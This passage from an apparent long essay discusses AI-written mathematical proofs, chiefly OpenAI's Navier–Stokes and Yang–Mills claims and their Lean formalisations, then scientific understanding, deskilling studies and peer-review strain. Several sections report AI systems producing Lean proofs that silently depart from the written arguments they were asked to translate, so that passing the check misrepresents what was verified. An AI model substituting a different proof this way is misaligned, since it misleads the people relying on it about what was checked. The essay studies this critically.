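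That confidence seems justified for the theorem. According to its description, the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* proves that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This is option C in the Clay Institute's official wording, and the code also proves option D, the equivalent for a fluid that repeats periodically in space. Mathematicians have had that wording since 2000, and its concepts are standard, so comparing the Lean statement with the official one is manageable and much easier than checking 26 textbooks.

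Reading the statement also shows that the theorem relies on an outside force, which leaves open whether a fluid without one might still flow smoothly forever.

### 722 manuscripts, some of them formalised

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, again written by an unreleased model. They are grouped into 372 "result families", and a family may contain several proofs or consequences of one result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot subscription. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

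Each of the ten results OpenAI published on 1 August came with a Lean proof, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on the company blog of noze. In October, only about 42% of the main results had one (Techno-Science, 2026). Somebody has to check the others by reading them. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, and the panel of mathematicians that advised it on the release did not endorse the findings.

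On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719. It also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Together these make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum because it counts only the faults already found. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs as they become available.

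Lean would catch a sign error in a written proof if the Lean proof followed it line by line, but an AI can produce a valid Lean proof without following the written one at all.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen published their study of this problem on the day of the October release. They distinguish between proving a theorem in Lean and translating a written argument into Lean. To prove the theorem, the AI starts from a statement already in Lean and searches for any proof the kernel accepts, using the written proof as a guide. To translate the argument, it has to preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and step, and only a translation that does this can be used to check whether the written argument is right.

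Their simplest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, according to which p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and both factors are nonnegative. Neither claim is true. At x = 0 the product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The right factorisation is

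p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x ≥ −1, so the theorem holds. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead worked out the correct roots and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A user who looked only at whether Lean accepted the proof would conclude that the original argument was sound.

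They found something similar in the Navier–Stokes release. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F on a two-dimensional surface and an operation, N⁻¹, that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives. According to the paper, controlling m + 4 derivatives of F is enough. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it requires control of m + 5 derivatives to reach the same conclusion.

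The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves of frequency k. If F has m + 4 derivatives under control, the wave at frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing the derivative can multiply that wave by as much as |k|, up to a constant, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m. This leaves 1/|k|³, whose sum over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative.

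The written version of this step is therefore fine, and anyone who knows Fourier series can confirm it by hand. The fifth derivative also does no harm in Lean, where F is infinitely differentiable. The mismatch matters only because Lean did not check the lemma printed in the paper.

Another mismatch is more fundamental. To show that two solutions must coincide, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. Its bound (numbered 10.19) depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions. The corresponding Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact, perhaps because that was easier to prove from scratch.

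Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They also used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. It took a little over three minutes on each of the two passages, although the questions told it where to look and what to suspect. It is encouraging that the model could find the discrepancies, since it had also written the Lean code. But the mathematicians still had to confirm them by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming, and they have done this for only two passages.

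OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That is plausible, but it would mean that the proof people are trying to read is not the one that was checked by computer. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. At a Royal Society meeting in October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

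An AI could be asked to translate the Lean proof back into English, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check the translation. The English version would at least start from an argument that is known to work. Length is a bigger obstacle. They report that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

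Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation, a task they describe as "harder than any computational problem". They compare it with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their argument extends the `sInf` example. Suppose a textbook author picks an equation from a list, defines a number as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and then states something obvious about that number. A faithful translator first has to find out whether the number exists. If it doesn't, the passage refers to a number that doesn't exist, and any Lean version that compiles has changed the meaning. When the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide correctly for every equation whether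 the number exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. More complex definitions of the same kind raise the difficulty without limit.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right, but it allows one that is right about nearly everything mathematicians write. An author who defines "the smallest n" normally proves that there is one, and if she hasn't, a human translator has the same problem. A careful translator, human or machine, could also ask the author or write "if such a number exists" into the Lean statement. This would add to the text, but visibly, which is much better than silently using 0 when there is no such number.

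The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code have a more ordinary cause. An AI whose task is to produce a proof that Lean accepts can stop when Lean accepts one. If the written argument has a gap, the AI has a reason to abandon it, because Lean would reject a faithful version. A stricter test of success should help, though Meta's experience suggests that asking other AI systems to apply the test isn't enough.

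The impossibility result concerns translating written text into Lean, so it doesn't affect the Navier–Stokes theorem. The theorem's statement is already in Lean, where anyone can compare it with the official wording.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The comparison was much harder with OpenAI's next claim. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks mathematicians to construct the theory rigorously (to prove that it "exists") and to prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), the written proof dated from 9 September, and the company had waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October.

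This time OpenAI published neither the code nor the 1,147-page paper, and left their release to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the written one.

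They had little earlier work to compare it with. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had formalised the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, one whose particles don't interact, only in March. Their paper, *Formalization of QFT*, presented this as a proof of concept.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines. It withheld the written proof, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Critics objected to the secrecy, and on 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed.

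In the statement that came with this release, Douglas and colleagues write that for a problem like this one the computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was not quite the one announced, because it was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission then passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that Lean could not have detected any more than it could the weak theorem.

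Some physicists and mathematicians may not accept even the stronger version. Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that OpenAI has proved this excluded kind. However, Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". That doesn't show that Woit is wrong, since a milestone need not satisfy the official conditions. The disagreement is about what should count as existence, which checking in Lean cannot resolve.

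As of late November, the formal theorem has passed its checks, the mass gap is still open, and the written proof is public. The same release includes claims about two larger theories, one of which OpenAI had presented as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit describes the committee's assessments of those claims as highly incomplete, and says its work on pure Yang–Mills theory mainly checks that the Lean code matches the written claims. That description is fair, though someone had to do that check first. Whether the 1,147 pages are correct as written is still open.

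### Why experiments have no equivalent

Even in theoretical physics, most results are not theorems. They rest on arguments that physicists trust without a rigorous proof. Douglas (2026) observes this about the result he formalised in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, a celebrated solution from the 1990s for which no rigorous proof is within reach. He instead writes down the physical assumptions as axioms. Lean can then check what follows from the axioms, but physicists still have to decide whether the axioms are true.

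In an experimental science, nearly everything of interest is in the assumptions. For the doctoral student's claim that a training method makes image classifiers worse at recognising rare birds, Lean could verify that she averaged the numbers in her files correctly, or that a statistical test is valid if the photographs are a random sample. It could not check whether a photograph labelled as a bittern shows a bittern, or whether her photographs resemble those a classifier would have to classify in a marsh. If a measurement were false, it would enter the proof as another premise, and Lean would still verify the reasoning that followed from it.

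Her claim is also hard to state formally. Mathematicians agreed on the wording of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, but ornithologists have no agreed definition of "rare" that suits every dataset, and "worse" depends on which errors matter. She could define both terms for her own paper, but a hospital laboratory still could not learn from a theorem about those definitions whether the method fails on rare diseases.

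Whether a paper's results can be machine-checked affects whether people can safely ignore it. In a reply to a reader of his blog, Woit says that an AI-written mathematics paper with a Lean-verified proof of something new and important contains something worthwhile, even if finding it takes a lot of digging. He sees no comparable reason to dig through an AI-written paper on quantum gravity. An AI-written biology paper has no such certificate either, so someone has to decide whether to spend a week testing it in the laboratory before anyone knows whether it is right.

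## Understanding a result: what it requires, and whether people can learn it from machines

A mathematician who has run the Lean check on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem knows that the theorem is true, but she may not understand why. People use the word "understanding" loosely, so it helps to define it by what a person can do. Someone who understands a result can explain why it holds, say which parts of the argument matter and which are routine, predict what would change if an assumption changed, and use the idea on a different problem.

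The doctoral student found that a training method makes image classifiers worse at recognising rare birds. If the reason is that the method rewards average accuracy, to which rare birds contribute almost nothing, she can predict that the weakness would shrink with equal numbers of photographs of each species. A hospital laboratory can also expect the same trouble with rare diseases. Even a fully correct table of accuracy figures would support neither conclusion.

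### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about this long before language models existed. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them all, which nobody could have done by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) pointed out in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, so belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way and then starts announcing results whose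 proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His colleagues have learned to trust him, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, and is more reasonable only because people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the quarrel over the four-colour theorem arose mainly because people wanted to know why it was true, and a list of checked cases didn't help them. Few doubted the theorem itself. He thought the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing it.

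Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, faster than anyone could absorb them. Within a few years most people had left the field. Colleagues were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning out" the subject, and his papers didn't convey how he thought. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into lecture notes, examples and a shared vocabulary, and many others joined in. His theorems were correct and important in both periods. Thurston was only one person, and others could ask him to explain his work. A company that releases 722 manuscripts in a day could drive researchers out of several fields at once.

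Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity helps to separate the problems. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all the steps that matter to its outcome, so a process that is opaque to someone today may not be next year. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the agents searching for the Navier–Stokes proof generated about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). That search may well be essentially opaque, meaning that nobody could ever follow all of it. The proof itself was opaque to nearly everyone on the day it came out, but it is 166 pages long, which a person can read.

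### Why science might need understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett gave the best-known warning about losing understanding. They argue that AI tools appeal to scientists because the tools promise to make up for human shortcomings, and that the same tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. They describe three such illusions.

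The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something in more detail than one does. In psychology experiments, people rated their understanding of zips and flush toilets highly, tried to write down how they work, and then lowered their ratings. A scientist with a model that predicts her data well may feel the same confidence, and she does not have to attempt an explanation.

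Researchers have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test but are considering only those that suit their AI tools. Someone who browsed the papers by FARS, which are all based on automated experiments, could easily forget the questions that need a microscope or an interview.

An AI tool reflects its developers' choices and its training data. Believing that it has no point of view, or that it combines everyone's, is an illusion of objectivity. An AI reviewer biased toward a certain style of paper will show that bias across thousands of reviews, and the consistency can look like impartiality.

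Together, the illusions could hide what Messeri and Crockett call monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Their article is an argument about risk, based largely on what psychologists know about people in general. It doesn't establish how many scientists have these illusions, or whether those who do make more mistakes.

Part of that argument would weaken if AI tools became good enough. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) try to make a case that would still hold. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, and imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without saying why. They think people should use its answers, but that people who relied on it could not explain why their vaccines worked or carry on if they lost it.

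They give three reasons for wanting people to understand. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a community anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the AI. And a society that can't understand or contest what it relies on isn't really governing itself. They conclude that a research task should be handed over only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims and keeps the skills to do so, and if accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

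The second reason will persuade the most people, because it doesn't require them to value understanding for its own sake. An accurate AI system may become inaccurate in a new domain, or pursue aims that aren't ours, and checking for this should not depend entirely on the system itself. But this reason depends on the present state of AI. Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would be weaker if people could verify that AI shared their aims. The argument would then have to rest on the other two reasons, which may not persuade someone with a sick child.

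The framework would still let people use results they do not yet understand. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise allow the use of a drug found by AI after clinical trials. The paper reporting it would label the finding "verified" but not yet "understood", and later papers that relied on it would have to disclose this. They admit that explaining things that already work takes resources away from finding new ones.

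They disclose their use of AI in unusual detail. Anthropic's Claude suggested the wording of their definition of understanding and of the test itself, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. Claude also identified four of the five objections that the paper answers, and drafted some of the answers from points the two supplied. None of this breaks their rules, which require only that authors can defend their claims without AI. But a reader can't tell from the paper whether they can, because a fluent answer to an objection is no longer good evidence that its author thought of it. They suggest testing this in job talks, oral examinations and replies to reviewers, although an author could get help with the replies too.

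### Why science might manage without it

Scientists have always relied on things they don't understand. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins from a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have collected all the evidence, and probably none could have justified every step of the analysis. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a physicist can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group, not to any single member. In both cases the result depends on trust between scientists, and a physicist who refused to trust anyone would know far less.

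The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that scientists can trust each other's instruments only if someone can take responsibility for them, and that no one can take full responsibility for an AI tool whose workings no one can fully grasp. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that this standard is too strict. He argues that a person can take responsibility for a system without knowing everything that happens inside it, by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

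Peters supports this with two comparisons. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although no one can trace what went on in the child's brain. That example seems weak, because a parent's liability gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. His other comparison, with scientists themselves, is much better. Their own minds are opaque to them, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be rationalisations made up afterwards. The scientific community copes by checking people from outside, with replication, reporting rules and training. Peters sees no reason in principle why developers and independent auditors couldn't do the same for AI. He adds that Koskinen's standard could let AI companies avoid accountability by saying that nobody is able to take responsibility for their products.

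Peters seems right that an opaque origin needn't matter. A proof is as good as its steps, whether it came from a dream or from 10,000 agents. It is harder when the AI gives only an answer, such as a prediction that a compound is toxic, with no argument anyone could inspect. Confidence then has to come from the tool's track record. But Peters is defending trust, and everything he says could be true of a perfectly trustworthy science that nobody understood.

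Computers can do many research tasks without any loss of insight. Héloïse Stevance, an astrophysicist at Oxford, looks for exploding stars in images from a sky survey called ATLAS. In *Computers can help us to do science*, she says she would need a year to compare one night's pictures by eye. The explosions fade within days or weeks, so she lets software pick out the candidates. No insight is lost because the science starts once she has found an explosion and asks what it produced.

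Stevance still prefers the simplest tool that works. Each complicated method adds to what she calls intellectual debt, the specialised knowledge that colleagues will need to understand its caveats. Peters says that when data come in well-organised tables, simple models that people can read often predict as well as neural networks. Some of the opacity in science therefore comes from a poor choice of method.

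### One expert who understands, or none

Heidari and Mohseni reply to Hardwig that when people trust a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result. Others can question that expert, hold her to account and learn from her. If no person understands an AI's output, those who trust it have no such expert to turn to.

This fits Hardwig's physicists, each of whom understood a part of the experiment. It also fits the four-colour theorem, because Appel and Haken had designed the strategy and people could understand the program that checked the cases. But human understanding of a result can dwindle even when no machines are involved. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages by about a hundred authors. Few people ever knew the whole argument, and many of them are now old or dead. A small group has spent decades writing a second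 version while there are still people able to do it. The community can be said to understand this theorem, but in practice that understanding depends on the health of a handful of people.

The ability to ask questions doesn't separate people from machines either. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatches in OpenAI's proof within minutes, faster than most experts would reply to an email. But a human expert adds independence, because her answer doesn't come from the system whose work is in doubt, and she has a reputation to lose if she gets it wrong. She can also train a successor, and no company can withdraw her, as Anthropic withdrew the model that had written the AI Scientist's code.

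How much it matters that someone understands a result depends on what people do with it. It makes little difference to a doctor prescribing a well-tested drug whether one pharmacologist understands the drug or none does. Understanding matters more when a patient falls outside the groups in the trial, or when a chemist wants to alter the molecule, because somebody then has to predict what has never been tested. It usually matters for a theorem too. Almost nobody needs just the fact that a forced fluid can break down, so most of the value of the Navier–Stokes proof comes from what mathematicians can do with its ideas.

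### Reading the Navier–Stokes proof

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the theorem but had so far learned almost nothing from its proof. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding". He was one of 25 Fields medallists who had signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans" and didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea was used elsewhere. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

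Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He was not a neutral reader, since he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been close to a solution themselves, and he suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs. But his complaint matches Gómez-Serrano's, and he was nearly as critical of his own preliminary results, which he had also written with a lot of help from AI and published in a hurry.

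Reading the proof for errors was slow too. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quotes Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University, who doubted that anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". Others were already trying to connect the proof to things they knew. By 12 September, four days after the release, the preprint *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) had restated the core of the construction to compare it with a 1998 exact solution for a fluid between porous walls.

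Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai did the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano wanted. They posted the first half of a "readable and accessible" account before the end of September and the second half in November. They made the proof readable by writing out the calculations and adding the reasons for them, which lengthened it from 166 pages to about 280.

In outline, the argument starts with a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point and speeds up as it does so. This flow doesn't quite obey the Navier–Stokes equations. Putting it into them leaves an extra term in a ring-shaped region around the axis. This term can't serve as the outside force acting on the fluid, because it grows without limit as the flow collapses and the official problem requires a smooth force. So the construction cancels it by adding fast ripples, called pulses, inside the ring.

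A ripple pushes the fluid back and forth equally, so the fluid's average velocity is zero. But the momentum the ripple carries depends on a product of two velocities, which can have a nonzero average. For example, the average of cos x over a full cycle is 0, but the average of cos² x is ½. A pulse can therefore move momentum steadily in one direction while the fluid only moves back and forth. If the pulses have the right strength, this steady transport cancels the leftover.

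Making a pulse a times as strong multiplies the momentum it carries by a², which is never negative, so pulses of one kind can push only in their own direction. The construction uses two kinds of pulse at each place, so it can cancel a leftover only if that leftover lies in the wedge between their two directions. Lei and Ren (2026) call this wedge a cone in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, and they spend much of the first half of their account designing a collapsing flow whose leftover stays inside it.

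The pulses create smaller errors, some of which point outside the cone. Adding a weak pulse of strength b to an existing pulse of strength a corrects these errors. The square of the combined strength is a² + 2ab + b². Since b can be positive or negative, so can 2ab, which allows a small correction to point in any direction. The b² term is smaller still, and the next round corrects it. After infinitely many rounds, the remaining force is smooth right up to the moment of breakdown.

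Someone who has followed this can do several of the things that mathematicians couldn't do in September. She can say that the wedge is essential and the bookkeeping isn't. She can predict that a collapsing flow whose leftover points the wrong way will be useless. She can also relate the idea, as Lei and Ren do, to convex integration, an established technique that uses oscillations to supply a missing average. They say the new part is that the background flow limits which pulses are possible, by first amplifying them and then letting friction damp them.

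That comparison also bears on who deserves credit. Buckmaster insisted to Scientific American that the key ideas belong to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had earlier made other fluid equations break down by applying a force. According to Lei and Ren, in the work that builds on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the flow from earlier layers of ripples strengthens each new layer, whereas OpenAI's pulses sustain a collapse designed in advance. The idea of using a force may still be Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's, but the mechanism looks distinct. This discussion required an understanding of the proof that a Lean certificate could not have provided.

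Lei and Ren (2026) claim no original mathematics in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, but they introduce a new, simpler model to explain the innermost part of the flow. In the second half, they also reconstruct the pressure only once per round, without OpenAI's intermediate reconstructions. Simplifications like these are decent evidence of understanding, because it is hard to remove a step safely without knowing what it was for. They also give some support to the written proof, which Lean never checked. But where Lei and Ren take a different route, their work supports OpenAI's strategy and not its text.

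Many experts cared most about what would happen without the force, which is less clear. Scientific American reported that the method relies so heavily on the force that there may be no way to extend the proof to work without it. Not everyone has accepted the result. In November, *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) ruled out, under extra conditions, a kind of breakdown that closely resembles OpenAI's. It concludes that OpenAI's proof must rely on a very delicate mechanism "if its result is true".

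For the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, OpenAI has a separate construction that needs no force. Zheng's *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (October 2026) presents what appears to be this construction as a set of notes. Another preprint from the same month, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), proposes to adapt the method to fluid seeping through porous material, and cites both the manuscript and its exposition. This is an example of using an idea elsewhere, but it counts as human understanding only to the extent that people did the adapting, which is hard to judge because many in the field now work with AI.

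So people could learn from this proof, but it took specialists months of work on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Most of the 719 manuscripts remaining from October's release will not attract that kind of attention, and explaining someone else's theorem does little for a researcher's career.

### What chess and Go players learned

Board games offer a longer record because programs overtook the best players years ago. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, writes that even the strongest chess grandmasters can't always explain why an engine prefers a move, and that people trust the move because the engine wins. He fears that people could come to trust scientific theories they can't explain, simply because the theories work. Chess has also produced the most direct test of whether experts can learn something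 new from a superhuman program.

The program was AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, without any human games. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The team searched these lists for what they called concepts, patterns that were present along the lines of play the program chose and absent along the ones it rejected.

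Most of these concepts would have been useless to a person, so the team filtered them. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from a few example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. They also discarded concepts that already appeared in games between strong human players.

Four top grandmasters then each tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, although they had received only positions and moves, with no explanation in words. Because there were only four players, and none practised without seeing the solutions, the study cannot show how much of the gain was due to the concepts. It also measured whether the players could use an idea in a new position, not whether they could explain it.

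The evidence from Go covers far more people. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's preferred move. The players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves had been. This is an encouraging sign, because one would expect less variety if players had only been memorising the machine's openings.

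It was a natural experiment without a control group, and other things in professional Go also changed in those years. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues looked more closely at about 25,000 professional games from around the time players first got a strong program they could run themselves. Play improved most early in the game, when there are the most possible continuations and players had relied most on tradition. Younger players improved more than older ones.

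Several conditions made this learning possible. A player can ask the program about any position, try her own move, and see at once how the program would refute it. She can do this thousands of times at almost no cost. Her wins and losses then show clearly whether she has learned anything. She also knows the game nearly as well as anyone alive, so she is close enough to the machine in skill to see what it is doing. In the chess study, the researchers had also selected ideas that could be taught.

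A research result has few of these advantages. Mathematics comes closest, because a reader with a Lean proof can delete an assumption and see which steps fail. This shows where the proof uses the assumption, though another proof might not need it. In biology, testing a similar change may take a month and a new batch of cells. Go players also wanted to get better, whereas a scientist under pressure to publish can use a result without studying it.

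### Whether working with AI weakens the skills to check it

People can learn from a machine only if they make an effort, and an assistant that supplies answers removes much of their reason to try. Randomised experiments have begun to measure this effect, mostly in learners.

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version, which teachers had instructed to give hints instead of full answers, and a third group had only their notes and textbooks. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than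 the third group. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the third group, so their large gain in practice led to no measurable gain in knowledge.

A smaller experiment is closer to research work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to check an AI's code. The assisted group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants, and this makes the unfavourable result more credible.

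People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Programmers who had it write everything tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain the concepts did much better. The programmers chose how to use it, so perhaps the more curious ones would have scored well anyway. But the pattern fits the Turkish result, in which changing the chatbot's instructions was enough to remove the harm.

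Both experiments tested people who were still learning, and for hours or weeks at most. Evidence on established experts is thinner and not randomised. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the months before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI afterwards. Some of the drop may be due to changes in the patients or the workload between the two periods.

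Experts can also keep their skill and fail to apply it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%. Heidari and Mohseni cite this study when they advise scientists to interpret a result themselves before asking an AI to. They also want early-career researchers to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. The programming experiment supports this advice, though the results with the tutoring chatbot suggest it may be stricter than necessary.

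Nobody has yet run a trial of this kind on scientists checking an AI-written study. It would need a few years, a group of doctoral students willing to be randomly assigned a way of working, and a final examination without AI, much like the comprehension audits that some researchers propose for AI companies. Meanwhile, laboratories are making that decision without evidence from such a trial. Jeannot worries less about students who lean on AI than about those whom nobody hires. If a system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution saves money by buying more computing and training fewer people, and it may be a decade before anyone notices that no experts are left to consult.

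## Journals and conferences under a growing load

Journals and conferences rely on volunteers to review a fast-growing number of papers. Josh Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports that journals on ScholarOne, the manuscript system he manages, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before. No one knows how many of these papers come from AI research systems that run whole studies. Most of the evidence so far concerns people who use chatbots to write up their own work, but their papers go to the same editors and reviewers.

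### From submission to decision

Organization Science, a leading management journal, screens papers in much the same way as other selective journals. A managing editor first checks for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor with a broad knowledge of the field then passes promising papers to a senior editor who knows the subject better. Either the deputy editor or the senior editor can reject a paper before outside reviewers see it, which is called a desk rejection.

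If the paper isn't rejected at this stage, the editor has to find reviewers, and many people decline. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of top past reviewers, to assess proposals for its 2026 workshops and recruited 353 of them, about a third, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*. That rate is discouraging for a group chosen mostly for its reviewing record, although reviewing proposals is a different job from reviewing papers.

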